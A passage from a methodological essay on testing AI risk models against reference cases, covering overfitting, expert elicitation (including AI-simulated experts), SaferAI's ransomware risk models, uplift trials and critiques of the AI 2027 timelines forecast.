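Cummins also rejects checking intuitions on cases that everyone agrees about, because if we already know that everyone agrees, including the person we are testing, "there is no point in administering the test".

That last objection applies much less to a risk model than to a person. We know in advance that the analyst thinks spam filters are safe, but not whether the analyst's formula will rate them as safe, and in the example it didn't. The objection does apply if the analyst fitted the formula to the spam filter, because then we know in advance what the formula will output.

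How well a reference case can test a risk model depends on where the agreed answer comes from. A spam filter's long record is evidence independent of the model, just as Galileo could measure a tower without his telescope. The judgement that a brand-new type of AI system is harmless is more like an unchecked intuition, even if many people share it.

Irikefe mainly replies that Cummins's standard is too strict, because eyesight would fail it too. An optician can test your eyes with a chart, but only by relying on someone's eyesight to know what is on the chart. You could check sight with touch or hearing, but you would be trusting senses that nobody had checked. Irikefe also cites the philosopher Edouard Machery's account of how Galileo tested his telescope on towers and other objects on Earth, not on lunar mountains, and how opponents such as Martin Horky exploited the lack of lunar tests.

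Weinberg, Crowley and colleagues (2012), in *Intuition & Calibration*, offer a less demanding standard that Galileo could meet. It requires known answers for part of the subject, and an account of how the instrument works that justifies trusting it on the rest. The towers gave Galileo the known answers, and an understanding of lenses gave some reason to think the telescope worked the same way when pointed at the Moon. Weinberg and colleagues think intuitions might one day meet this standard but don't yet.

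Irikefe is more optimistic about intuitions on realistic cases, such as stories about whether someone knows something or only believes it by luck. He argues that we judge these cases with the same abilities we use every day. He cites a study in which people in 23 countries judged such a story, set in a hospital, and roughly 70% to 90% gave the answer most philosophers give. He is much less willing to trust intuitions about people who split in two or get teleported, because those cases would require different physical or biological laws.

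Agreement across 23 countries shows that an intuition is stable, but not that it is correct. Even if Irikefe is right, his defence applies much better to the reference cases than to the target case. People have used spam filters for decades, but nobody has everyday experience of AI systems much more capable than humans, so there is little reason to trust a strong feeling that such a system would be safe or dangerous. If a risk model's verdict on such a system mainly repeats that feeling, the model gives no further reason to trust it.

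### The problem of the criterion

The argument about eyesight leads to an old difficulty, which the philosopher Roderick Chisholm called the "problem of the criterion". We need some correct answers to tell which methods are reliable, but we seem to need a reliable method to tell which answers are correct. We could choose a method first and accept the answers it gives, start from particular answers and judge methods by them, or doubt that we know either. Chisholm started from particular answers and admitted that doing so begs the question.

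Someone who rejects a scheme because it gives a spam filter 5% is making the same choice as Chisholm. That is sensible here because we know far more about spam filters than about how to convert trait scores into probabilities. The choice gets harder to defend as the cases become more contentious. Two analysts who start from opposite answers about a powerful AI model could each build a scheme that produces their own answer, without learning anything about the model.

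### When fitting a case still counts as evidence

Suppose one builder adjusts a model until it gets the spam filter right, and another builder's model gets it right without adjustment. Most people would be more impressed by the second model. Philosophers call the first kind of success "accommodation" and the second "prediction", and they disagree about how much the difference matters. Some hold that only predictions can support a theory. Others hold that it doesn't matter whether the theory or the facts came first, because the theory fits the facts equally well either way.

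Hitchcock and Sober (2004) take a middle position in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, suggesting that accommodation is a bad method only when the researcher fails to guard against overfitting, which means fitting a theory so closely to the data that it captures accidental quirks. *Model Selection* explains that larger models run a greater risk because they contain more possibilities and so can match random noise more closely. In a reference case, the equivalent of noise would be an arbitrary choice in how somebody wrote down the agreed answer.

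If Hitchcock and Sober are right, a model's fit should be judged by how easily the model could have matched other answers. When a formula with one adjustable number fits twenty varied cases, that is some evidence for it, even if the builder looked at all twenty first, whereas a formula with twenty adjustable numbers might have fitted any twenty answers.

Gelman and colleagues defend repairing models on related grounds. They acknowledge that changing a model because it did badly on some data uses those data twice. But they think a model that has survived severe tests of its assumptions often deserves more trust than a preregistered model that nobody has tested. This is a good reason to allow repairs, though the tests have to include some that the builder didn't use to guide the repairs.

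### How two agreed answers can produce a third

Here is an invented model with no safeguard against overfitting. It rates each AI system's capability from 0 to 10 and sets the log-odds of danger to a + b × capability. To set a and b, the builder looks for two cases that everyone agrees on. The builder writes down a 0.1% chance of danger for a system with capability 0, which is obviously safe, and 99% for a system with capability 10, which is obviously dangerous.

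A probability of 0.1% has log-odds of about −6.91, so a is −6.91. A probability of 99% has log-odds of about 4.60, so b must be (4.60 + 6.91) / 10, or 1.15. The disputed system has a capability of 6, so its log-odds are −6.91 + 6 × 1.15, or almost exactly 0. The builder announces that the disputed system has a 50% chance of being dangerous, according to a model that gets both uncontroversial cases right.

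Suppose the builder had instead given the safe system a 0.001% probability of danger. Then a is −11.51, b is 1.61, and the log-odds at capability 6 are about −1.85, so the disputed system's probability of danger falls to 14%.

Nobody's opinion has changed. People agreed that the system with capability 0 was safe, without specifying whether its chance of being dangerous was 0.1% or 0.001%. The builder chose that number, perhaps without much thought, and the model's output for the disputed system depends on it. The table shows the output at capability 6 for several ways of writing "obviously safe" and "obviously dangerous" as probabilities.

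| Probability for "obviously safe" | "Obviously dangerous" written as 99% | Written as 99.9% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 50% | 80% |
| 0.01% | 28% | 61% |
| 0.001% | 14% | 39% |
| One in a billion | 0.4% | 1.6% |

Each time the builder makes the "safe" probability ten times smaller, the odds at capability 6 fall by a factor of about 2.5. If people had agreed only on "at most 0.1%" and "at least 99%", the verdict could be anything from almost 0% to almost 100%.

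The claim that the model "gets both cases right" is also uninformative. A straight line can pass through any two points, so the builder could have fit the model equally well to the opposite answers, with the weakest system dangerous and the strongest one safe.

The straight line was a further assumption. If the log-odds rise with the square of capability, the same answers of 0.1% and 99% give 6% at capability 6 rather than 50%. Both versions have two parameters and match both cases perfectly.

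*Simulations in Statistical Workflows* (2025) calls it a "hard problem" to turn knowledge that isn't in the form of probabilities into a definite prior. In this example, the builder just chose a number, and a reader who sees only the 50% wouldn't know that the number mattered. Forecasts of when AI will reach some milestone raise similar disputes about fitted curves.

### What would make the fit legitimate

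To improve the model, the builder could look for an agreed answer backed by independent evidence. Suppose people have used 1,000 systems with a capability of 3, and two turned out to be dangerous. That observed frequency of 0.2% doesn't depend on anyone's feelings about the system at 6. Using the straight line, the 0.1% version predicts about 31 dangerous systems out of 1,000, and the 0.001% version predicts about one. The record almost rules out the 0.1% version, which gives the builder a reason other than intuition to prefer 0.001%.

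A panel's judgement can also have independent support if the panel can give reasons for it that don't assume an answer about the target case. For example, the panel could point out that a program can't send messages or control any equipment, but not that it is nothing like the systems they worry about.

The builder also needs more cases than free parameters. A line with two parameters needs a third case to test it. Builders should count every number they could have adjusted, including those they left alone. For example, the four-trait scheme has four weights and a conversion table. If the table has ten rows, the scheme has 14 adjustable numbers, and a good match on ten cases would be unremarkable. Near-copies don't help, so fifteen spam filters wouldn't be enough either. Choosing between a straight line and a squared one also adds freedom, even though the choice isn't a parameter in the formula.

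Some cases should stay out of the fitting. The builder could set a and b from the cases at 0 and 10 and ask a colleague to withhold the record for capability 3 until the model is final. Passing this case would be stronger evidence than passing the other two, because the model could have failed it. The builder can use the case this way only once, because if the model fails and the builder repairs it in response, the case has become part of the fitting and the repaired model needs a new held-out case.

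Passing a held-out case doesn't show which structure is right either. The squared version with answers of 0.1% and 99% predicts about three dangerous systems out of 1,000 at capability 3, which is also close to the observed two. It gives 6% for the disputed system, while the straight line with 0.001% gives 14%. Since this evidence doesn't rule out either version, the builder should report both estimates.

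A model builder can easily count the same evidence twice by accident. Suppose a type of system has a clean record, and that record has a likelihood ratio of 0.1 for the claim that the type is dangerous. Someone who starts at 50% should end up at about 9%. But if the builder asks experts for a prior, they may already know about the clean record and answer 9% because of it. If the builder then updates on the record again, the result is about 1%. To avoid this, the builder can ask the experts what they took into account, or ask for a prior that ignores the record and check that they can explain how the record would change it.

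Finally, the builder should leave out each case in turn, refit the model and check whether the verdict on the target case changes. The table shows this check for the straight line, using the cases at 0, 3 and 10.

| Case left out | Verdict at 6 if "safe" is 0.001% | Verdict at 6 if "safe" is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Capability 0 | 17% | 17% |
| Capability 3 | 14% | 50% |
| Capability 10 | 29% | 0.4% |

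With 0.001%, the verdict stays between 14% and 29%. That range may be precise enough for a regulator who demands extra safeguards above 5%, but not for one whose threshold is 20%. With 0.1%, the verdict ranges from 0.4% to 50%, so any single figure would depend mostly on which cases the builder happened to include.

Many AI risk models can't meet all these conditions because there are too few observed cases. Their builders can still set parameters from agreed answers, but they should present the output as a summary of what somebody believes, as Winsten suggested. For example, they can say, "If you think the weakest system has a 0.001% chance of being dangerous and the strongest a 99% chance, and you think the log-odds rise in a straight line, you should believe 14%." This statement is true and useful, and someone who finds the 14% absurd can work out which of the three assumptions to give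 up.

### What the builder should publish

The dated plan described earlier records what the builder intended to do. Builders also need to record what they did, because most models change after their first test. Schad and colleagues consider it useless to register one rigid model unless researchers already know exactly what the model should be. They suggest registering the initial model, the summary statistics for testing it and the principles for choosing a new version.

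Honesty about whether a prediction came before the data is essential. *State of the field*, a paper on why novel predictions matter, discusses a scientist who pretends to have predicted data they already had, and quotes a comparison of this lie to fabricating results. A builder who tunes a model to give the agreed answer for the spam filter, then lists the spam filter among the model's successes, is doing something similar, even if every number in the report is correct.

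*Applying Bayesian Analysis Guidelines to Empirical Software Engineering Data* recommends stating which published results, common sense or "folk knowledge" justify each prior. A record for the invented model could look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Grounds for each answer | Capability 0: panel agreed on "safe", builder chose the number. Capability 3: two dangerous systems out of 1,000. Capability 10: panel agreed on "dangerous", builder chose the number. |
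| Use of each case | 0 and 10 set the parameters. 3 was held out for the first version and has guided repairs since. |
| Versions tried | Straight line with 0.1%, rejected because it predicted 31 dangerous systems at capability 3. Straight line with 0.001%, kept. Squared version with 0.1%, also consistent with the record. |
| Verdict at 6 for each version | 50%, 14% and 6% |
| Range when leaving out one case | 14% to 29% for the version kept |
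| Held-out cases still unused | None |

Readers especially need to see the verdicts on rejected versions. If a builder made five repairs and every one lowered the risk estimate, readers should know that, even if each repair was reasonable on its own.

A reviewer who has this record can ask:

- Would the model have matched the agreed cases if their answers had been different?
- Who turned "safe" into a number, and what happens to the verdict if that number is ten times smaller?
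- Did the builder know how each repair would affect the target case before choosing it?
- What evidence supports the repair, apart from the failure that prompted it?
- Did the people who supplied the prior already know about the evidence that the model then counts?
- Which case, if left out, changes the verdict most, and how good are the grounds for its answer?

The reviewer can also propose a new test. Schad and colleagues suggest that critics turn an objection into a specific statistic that they expect the model to get wrong. A reviewer who suspects that a risk model only measures how alarming a system sounds could describe a frightening but harmless system, such as a chatbot that constantly threatens to destroy the world but can only print text. The reviewer could then ask the builder to run the model on it unchanged.

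## Checking threat models of AI misuse

The natural reference case for a threat model of AI misuse is the same attack by people who don't use AI. For example, criminals broke into company networks long before AI models could help them, and there are records of their successes. If a threat model's estimates for attacks without AI don't come close to matching those records, it is a poor guide to what AI adds.

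The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to model risks with "state of the art" methods but doesn't define them, and Jackson and colleagues report that there is no consensus on what they are. One candidate is the research organisation SaferAI's method, which Murray and colleagues described in December 2025. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) uses it to build nine risk models of cyberattacks.

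### From attackers to damage in six steps

The modellers first choose scenarios, each combining a type of attacker, target and attack. The nine cyber scenarios range from amateur phishing to espionage by a leading state. The modellers then break each scenario into the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success at each step of the attack, and the damage. Third, they estimate all of these for attackers who make little or no use of AI, which gives the baseline risk.

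The last three steps add AI. The modellers first pick benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for measuring AI models. Here they used Cybench and BountyBench, which each contain 40 security tasks. Experts then estimate how each factor would change if attackers had an AI model that could solve a particular task but nothing harder. Finally, a computer repeatedly draws a value for each factor from the experts' ranges and multiplies these values, which gives a range for the yearly damage.

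In the scenario the team documents most fully, criminal groups of about ten people attack small and medium-sized companies. They steal a company's data, encrypt the originals and demand a ransom.

| Factor without AI | Most likely value | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Groups making this kind of attack | 10 | 1 to 40 |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 75 to 500 |
| Getting into the network | 60% | 25% to 90% |
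| Running malicious code | 50% | 20% to 90% |
| Gaining administrator rights | 70% | 25% to 90% |
| Spreading to other machines | 65% | 50% to 80% |
| Five other technical steps | 80% to 90% each | 60% to 100% |
| Victim pays | 30% | 15% to 50% |

Multiplying the most likely values for the nine technical steps gives a 6.4% chance that an attempt succeeds. Ten groups making 200 attempts a year each would therefore carry out about 130 successful attacks a year. If each of the nine probabilities were 10% too high, the product would be 2.4 times too high.

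### Recorded attacks as inputs

The team uses recorded attacks mainly to set the baseline in its cyber models, and leaves most of the comparison between the models' output and real-world data for future work. For example, it based the figure of 200 attempts a year on three estimates: 150 from how much work ten people can handle, 350 from historical records, and 400 from how often a group would need a success to stay motivated. It gave most weight to the first.

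The historical estimate depends partly on an assumption. Attackers publish very little about their failures, so the records count successes. To estimate attempts, the team multiplied three or four successes per person per year by ten people, then divided by an assumed 10% chance of success, which gave about 350 attempts a year. With the 6.4% chance implied by the table, the same records would give about 550.

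It is also unclear whether the recorded successes are per person or per group. Several records give successes per "affiliate", meaning a customer of a ransomware service. The team treats an affiliate as one person in this calculation but elsewhere defines it as the whole ten-person group. If the whole group has only three or four successes a year, the estimate drops to about 35 attempts, well below the published range.

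Other records are even less reliable. One source reports 493 million ransomware attempts in 2022. The team notes that this would mean about 160,000 attempts per criminal, and suspects the source counts every phishing email or network scan as an attack.

The team's appendix contains enough information for a rough check of the risk model's output. It cites about 2,500 ransomware attacks worldwide in the first quarter of 2025, or 10,000 a year. The estimate of 200 doesn't directly use this figure. The team assumes that about 40% of attacks hit companies of the right size, 40% involve both theft and encryption, and 29% start with the right kind of break-in, which leaves about 460 attacks a year. Ten-person groups make up 29% of affiliates but about two-thirds of the people involved, so they might be responsible for between 130 and 310 of these attacks. The risk model's 130 is at the bottom of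 that range.

This is a pass, but not a very informative one. The number of groups alone could range from 1 to 40, which would put the prediction between 13 and 510 attacks. The calculation also uses the same 40% and 29% shares on both sides, so it can't reveal errors in them. One of these shares is especially doubtful, since the team's sources give figures from 41% to 96% for the proportion of ransomware attacks that involve data theft or a second form of extortion.

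Ransoms can be checked in a similar way. US victims of the LockBit ransomware service paid $91 million over about 1,700 attacks, or about $53,000 per attack. If 30% of victims paid, the average payment was about $180,000, compared with about $100,000 in the scenario. The team also cites a survey in which companies of this size paid $330,000 on average, although the average demand was $109,000. Victims seldom pay three times the demand, so the two figures may have been swapped. Ransoms are also only part of the damage, because companies have to pay for recovery too.

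### Planting false estimates

An expert reviewed each baseline model, and Murray and colleagues tested whether such a review catches mistakes. They falsified three of the 12 probabilities in the ransomware scenario, changing 50% to 85%, 70% to 90%, and 90% to 25%, and rewrote the reasoning to fit. Then they sent the scenario to one expert with a warning that it might contain false values.

He objected to all three. He called the first "probably a little high" and suggested 60%, said the second felt "a little high, too", and disagreed more firmly with the third. The team concludes that his view was closer to the original estimate each time.

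The three false estimates were positive controls, and the nine genuine ones could have served as negative controls. But Murray and colleagues don't report how he reacted to the genuine ones, and the value of the test depends on that. If he objected to only three of the 12 estimates, the chance of picking exactly the false ones by luck was 1 in 220. If he objected to nine, the chance of including all three false ones by luck was 38%. This is a real concern because the warning gave him a reason to look for faults in every estimate.

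Three detections by one person are also weak evidence about reviewers in general. A reviewer who catches only 40% of false values would catch all three 6% of the time. The planted errors were large, too, so the test doesn't show whether he would have noticed a change from 50% to 60%. He may also have been influenced by the numbers he saw. He suggested 60% when shown 85%, but he might have accepted 50% if he had seen that instead. The cyber report acknowledges that reviewers who receive a finished model may anchor on its values.

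Still, the test illustrates why it helps to review the steps separately. With all three false values, the overall chance of success falls only from 6.4% to 3.9%, because two of the errors push it up and one pushes it down. Someone who checked only the total could easily have missed the errors. A stronger test would use several experts, randomly choose which estimates to falsify for each expert, include small errors, and report every objection.

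### When AI seems to make attackers worse

Part of the right answer about uplift is known in advance. Access to an AI model shouldn't normally reduce the damage attackers do, because they can choose not to use it. The cyber risk models pass this check in seven of the nine scenarios. In the other two, espionage by a leading state and ransomware against large companies, AI models at the level of October 2025 appear to lower the expected damage.

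This could be partly real, because an attacker might trust a bad suggestion and waste time on it. But Murray and colleagues also identify a fault in how they collected the estimates. Human experts estimated uplift for only one scenario, the ransomware attacks on smaller companies. For the other eight, the team used AI models prompted to answer as particular kinds of security specialist. These simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had, which can lower the average even when the most likely value goes up.

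Suppose the most likely baseline value for some factor is 10, with a range from 1 to 40. The team's formula for the average adds the lowest value, the highest value and four times the most likely value, then divides by six, which gives 13.5. If a simulated expert thinks AI would raise the most likely value to 11, with a range from 8 to 14, the average falls to 11. The expert estimated an increase, but the risk model records a 19% decrease. Asking for the percentage change in each factor and applying it to the whole baseline range would avoid this.

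The human experts made related mistakes. One gave a value three times lower than the baseline, apparently without considering the baseline. Another gave the same estimate for every level of AI capability.

### Testing the simulated experts

The simulated experts supply most of the uplift estimates, so their reliability matters a great deal. Quarks and colleagues (2025) gave them four tests, which Murray and colleagues summarise:

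- Can they tell from descriptions of Cybench tasks how long the fastest human team took to solve each one?
- Do they predict more uplift from AI models that can solve harder tasks?
- Do their estimates move in the right direction when the attacker becomes more skilled or the defences improve?
- Do they follow the same trends as human experts, for similar reasons?

The simulated experts did reasonably well on all four tests. Only the first has observed answers, but it concerns the difficulty of puzzles rather than the success of criminals. The second and third check only the direction of a change, not its size. In the fourth, the simulated experts closely matched one of two human groups. Unless the researchers decided beforehand which group should count, that test is lenient because it gave two chances of a match.

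SaferAI also checked whether the simulated experts gave similar answers when they saw an AI model's results on one benchmark or on a related one. The uplift estimates differed by at most 3.6 percentage points. The answers were therefore consistent, but this check can't detect an error that affects both sets of answers in the same way.

The later cyber report had less favourable results. For some factors, the simulated experts predicted less uplift from an AI model that could solve harder tasks, even though the prompt said it could solve all the easier ones too. In the one scenario that humans also estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, were up to 70% lower.

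Such differences compound, so if the simulated estimates of attackers, attempts and damage were each half the human ones, the total would be an eighth as large. The human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was sometimes more than ten times the simulated one. Nobody knows which group is closer to the truth, but if the humans are, the results for the other eight scenarios could be far too low.

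### Predicting hidden benchmark scores

In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) tested simulated experts on questions with known answers. They took the published scores of AI agents on three cybersecurity benchmarks, hid one score at a time, and asked a panel of five simulated experts to predict it from the other scores and from descriptions of the agents and tasks. The table gives the results for panels run on two leading AI models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1. A correlation of 1 would mean the predictions rose exactly in line with the true scores.

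| Benchmark | Correlation with true scores | Average error | Average error of a simple guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| BountyBench | 0.95 to 0.97 | 5.7 to 6.1 points | 12.3 points |
| Cybench | 0.97 to 0.98 | 4.5 to 4.9 points | 20.0 points |
| CyberGym | 0.91 to 0.93 | 4.9 to 5.6 points | 16.7 points |

The panels clearly beat the simple guess, which is the average of the other agents' scores. They probably weren't just remembering the answers, at least for BountyBench and CyberGym, which came out after the two AI models' training data ended. An early version of Cybench came out before that, so its result is less certain.

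The accuracy largely disappeared when Lorenz and Fritz hid the names of the agents and benchmarks. The correlation fell to −0.22 on Cybench and −0.40 on CyberGym. On BountyBench, where they measured it separately within each type of task, it fell from 0.71 to 0.30. Revealing the agents' names restored most of the lost accuracy, while describing only the benchmark made little difference.

The design of the test makes a negative correlation likely. If three agents score 10%, 20% and 30%, and someone guesses each score by averaging the other two, the guesses will be 25%, 20% and 15%, so the lowest score gets the highest guess. The negative figures therefore mean little more than that the panels had no useful information.

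Lorenz and Fritz reasonably count this as a success, because a good estimator should get worse when it loses relevant evidence. But the result also shows that the panels' accuracy came from knowing something about the named AI models and judging which were stronger. They have no such names to rely on when they estimate how often a criminal group would succeed with an AI model that doesn't exist yet.

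The plausible ranges that the simulated experts gave with their predictions are more worrying for risk models. The true score fell inside the range in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. Lorenz and Fritz warn against reading these ranges as calibrated intervals. If the errors followed a normal distribution, the ranges would have to be 1.3 to 3.2 times as wide to contain the true score 90% of the time. A risk model that treated them as 90% ranges would understate its uncertainty.

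On CyberGym, the error was largest when the hidden agent outperformed every agent the panel had seen. Developers usually want a risk estimate for this situation, when a new AI model is better than all previous ones.

Lorenz and Fritz also compared simulated panels with human experts in three earlier studies, including one on melting ice sheets, and found agreement on most quantities. In SaferAI's ransomware scenario, they traced one systematic gap between the two panels to an ambiguous question. After they clarified the question and ran the panel again, the estimates were consistent. They fixed the question only because the result looked suspicious, as with the bugs in the election forecast, so they may have missed ambiguous questions on which the two panels happened to agree.

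### Weighting experts by their record

SaferAI gives every expert equal weight. The risk analyst Roger Cooke developed a method that gives more weight to experts who do well on questions with known answers. Each expert answers perhaps ten or twenty such questions from their own field, as well as the questions the analyst cares about. For each question, they give three values that they think the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of being below.

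The method then scores each expert on calibration and information. If an expert is well calibrated, about one of 20 answers should fall below the stated range, nine in its lower part, nine in its upper part and one above it. Information measures how narrow the ranges are, because an expert who says "between zero and a billion" every time is well covered but useless. The formula is:

weight = calibration score × information score

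An expert whose calibration score is below a cutoff gets no weight at all.

The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. For example, if one expert's 20 answers fall 2, 8, 9 and 1 across the four regions, which is close to perfect, the score is about 0.83. If an overconfident expert's answers fall 5, 5, 5 and 5, the score is about 0.00014. Even if the overconfident expert's ranges were three times as informative, the first expert would get about 2,000 times as much weight.

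Judging the weights on the same questions that set them would be circular, so researchers use cross-validation. *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) set the weights using 80% of the known-answer questions in each of 33 studies and tested them on the rest. Performance weighting beat equal weighting in 26 of the 33 studies on a measure that combines calibration and information. The advantage came from narrower ranges. Performance-weighted combinations were about twice as informative as equally weighted ones, but somewhat less well calibrated. That may be a bad trade for a risk model meant mainly to warn about rare and extreme damage.

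Critics also object that skill on the known questions may not carry over to the real ones. Cross-validation can't settle this, because it tests experts on more questions of the same kind. In cybersecurity, a known question might be how many ransomware attacks a company reported last year, while the real question might be how many more people would attempt such attacks if they had a much better AI model. Someone who follows the statistics closely could do very well on the first without having any special insight into the second.

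I think the method would still be useful as a filter, since

 an expert whose ranges keep missing last year's figures is unlikely to do better on a harder question.

### Testing one step in a randomised trial

Researchers can test parts of a threat model by experiment, though not the total damage from AI misuse. In an uplift trial, they randomly assign people to attempt a task with or without an AI model and compare the success rates. Murray and colleagues hope to register predictions for such trials in advance and expect them to be among the least noisy checks available.

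*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a trial in which 153 novices attempted a series of laboratory tasks with either AI assistance or only the internet. About 5% of the AI group and 7% of the internet group completed the core sequence, a difference that was not statistically significant. The AI group did slightly better on most individual tasks, and a later analysis estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely (95% range 0.74 to 2.62).

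A threat model based on no uplift and one based on AI doubling the chance of success would both pass this check. If the estimate is treated as roughly normal on a logarithmic scale, the result is only about 1.07 times as probable under no uplift as under a doubling, so someone who thought the two equally likely before the trial should still think them about equally likely.

Larger trials would distinguish better between such claims, but they are expensive. To have an 80% chance of detecting an increase from 50% to 60% at a single step, researchers would need nearly 400 people in each group. Developers will probably have released better AI models by the time the trial ends. Researchers also can't test some attackers, such as the espionage units of leading states, because those states won't let them take part. And a trial of one step doesn't measure how many people would attempt an attack,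 which can matter as much as their chance of success.

### Capabilities that arrived early

Conditional forecasts offer another partial check, because the condition may be met long before any harm occurs. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 forecasters with strong track records. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, or at 1.5% if AI models could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting.

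Most of the experts didn't expect AI models to reach that level until after 2030, but tests done around the time of the study indicated that one already had.

The experts were therefore wrong about timing, but this doesn't show that 1.5% is wrong. Nor would a year without an epidemic, since such a year is very likely at either 0.3% or 1.5%. What the experts should now believe depends on why they were surprised. If they underestimated AI progress but understood what the test measures, they should raise their estimate to 1.5%. If they thought only an extraordinarily capable AI model could pass, and then learned that an existing model had, they might reasonably decide that passing is less dangerous than they had assumed. Asking the same experts again, now that they know the test result, would help show which explanation is right.

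### Predicting changes in real attacks

SaferAI's ransomware model makes one prediction that outsiders could check. It implies that once AI models can solve nearly all of BountyBench, each criminal group will launch substantially more attacks of the kind described above. Murray and colleagues expect the increase to be large enough for companies that track cyberattacks to notice.

Attacks change for many reasons besides AI. One of the cyber report's sources found that ransomware payments fell by about 36% in 2024, the year police disrupted LockBit. Another counted 40% more active ransomware groups than the year before. A 30% uplift could easily go unnoticed among changes that large. AI models also keep improving while the attacks change, so it is hard to attribute a rise in attacks to any particular level of capability.

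The risk models leave out some of these influences. They assume attackers have unrestricted access to the AI model, and they don't include improvements in defence. If attacks rose less than predicted, the modellers could attribute the shortfall to strong safeguards, slow adoption by criminals or better defences, and any of these explanations might be true. To make the prediction a real test, they would need to state beforehand how much they expect attacks to rise, by when, and which explanations for a shortfall they would accept.

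## Checking capability forecasts and catastrophe estimates against known events

Benchmark scores go back several years, so people who forecast AI capabilities can test their models by running them on a past period and comparing the output with what happened. They call this a backcast.

In a proper backcast, the forecaster first fixes the model, including its equations and the rule for setting its parameters. They then hide all the data after a certain date, set the parameters from the earlier data alone, predict the hidden period, and compare the predictions with the hidden data. A curve drawn through all the data is much weaker evidence, however well it fits, because the forecaster chose it to fit them.

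Suppose the best AI model can now complete tasks that take a person an hour, and that this length will next double in 6 months. If every later doubling also takes 6 months, the length reaches about 1,000 hours in five years. If each doubling instead takes 10% less time than the last, the doublings take 6 months, 5.4 months, 4.86 months and so on. Infinitely many of them fit into 6 / (1 − 0.9) = 60 months, so the length becomes infinite in the same five years.

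| | Steady doubling | Accelerating growth |
|---|---|---|
| Previous 10 doublings took | 60 months | 112 months |
| Previous 5 doublings took | 30 months | 42 months |
| Next doubling takes | 6 months | 6 months |
| Next 10 doublings take | 60 months | 39 months |

The curves are similar today but differ widely in the past. Five years ago, the best AI model could manage tasks of about 3.5 seconds according to the steady curve and 38 seconds according to the accelerating one. Even a crude measurement from that time could be enough to distinguish the two.

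Unfortunately, a forecaster who prefers steady doubling can keep that model by changing the rate. If the old measurement was 38 seconds, a doubling time of 9.1 months fits both that and today's value of one hour. Thirty months ago, steady doubling gives 6.1 minutes and the other curve gives 4.2, a gap that measurement error could easily hide. Yet five years from now, steady doubling gives 96 hours and the other curve gives infinity.

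Hiding data makes the test harder to pass. Suppose growth is accelerating and the forecaster sees only the first 30 months of the record, in which the figure rose from 38 seconds to 4.2 minutes. Steady doubling at that rate would give 28 minutes for today, less than half the true figure.

### The AI 2027 timelines model

The best-known dispute about backcasting concerns *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025), a month-by-month scenario of how AI might become superintelligent in 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues considered 2027 the most likely single year, but their median dates were later.

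A supplement to the scenario contained a model of when a company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI that does the coding work of AI research about 30 times as fast and as cheaply as a human. The main forecasters were Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic. The simpler of their two methods used measurements by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, of how long a task can be before an AI model's success rate falls below 80%. (Cotra's forecast used the easier standard of 50%.)

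The method started from a task length of 15 minutes, which initially doubled every 4.5 months. It assigned roughly 40% probability to a constant doubling time and 40% to each doubling taking 10% less time than the last. In both cases, it added a further speedup to reflect AI doing more of the research. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need to handle ten-year tasks, while Jurkovic thought tasks of a month and a half would be enough.

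### Running the model backwards

In June 2025, the computational physicist titotal examined the method's equations and code in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. titotal pointed out that the accelerating curve becomes infinite after 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months, whatever its starting point. A Reddit user had lowered the starting point from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still 2026, although the median moved to 2035.

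If the best AI model could only do nanosecond tasks, nobody would expect it to replace programmers the following year, so this is a reference case with an obvious answer.

titotal then ran the model backwards. It implied that AI progress was 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022, whereas Jurkovic himself thought that AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by only 3% to 30%. The median accelerating curve also failed to match METR's past measurements. The steady one came closer, but not very close.

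A rough calculation shows how the two faults are connected. METR's figure for GPT-3, which OpenAI released in mid-2020, was 2 seconds, and getting from there to 15 minutes takes about 8.8 doublings. Without the extra speed-ups, this would take 40 months with steady doubling and 69 months on the accelerating curve. It actually took a little under 60 months. If research was much slower in the past, both calculated times get longer, which brings the steady-doubling time closer to the actual one and moves the accelerating curve's time further from it.

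titotal's broader objection was that the data can't choose between curves. They fitted two accelerating curves with three parameters each to METR's 11 data points, and the difference in fit was negligible. One became infinite by 2030, while the other reached tasks of a few months. They then drew six curves, each with a plausible excuse for any data it missed, and got dates for a superhuman coder ranging from less than a year away to never.

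They also found that a widely shared graph of the scenario's "prediction" didn't come from the forecasting model. According to the graph's caption, each doubling got 15% easier, but the model used 10%. Two of the scenario's writers had cited new AI models that landed near this curve as support for their forecast, but a match with a different curve is weak evidence for the forecasting model.

### What the forecasters corrected and what they defended

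Lifland's team paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes and traced the poor backcast largely to a bug. In the code, AI multiplied the speed of research by 1.1 at the start and, in Lifland's median case, by 8.5 once a superhuman coder existed. Halfway between, the code used the geometric mean of those numbers, about 3.1. Lifland had meant to average only the part above 1, which gives √(0.1 × 7.5) + 1, or about 1.9. With his intended formula, the multiplier never falls below 1, so it can't imply that AI tools used to slow research down.

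Fixing the bug pushed the median date back by nine months. Together with points from another critic, Peter Johnson, and a few of the team's own changes, the corrections moved Lifland's median from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

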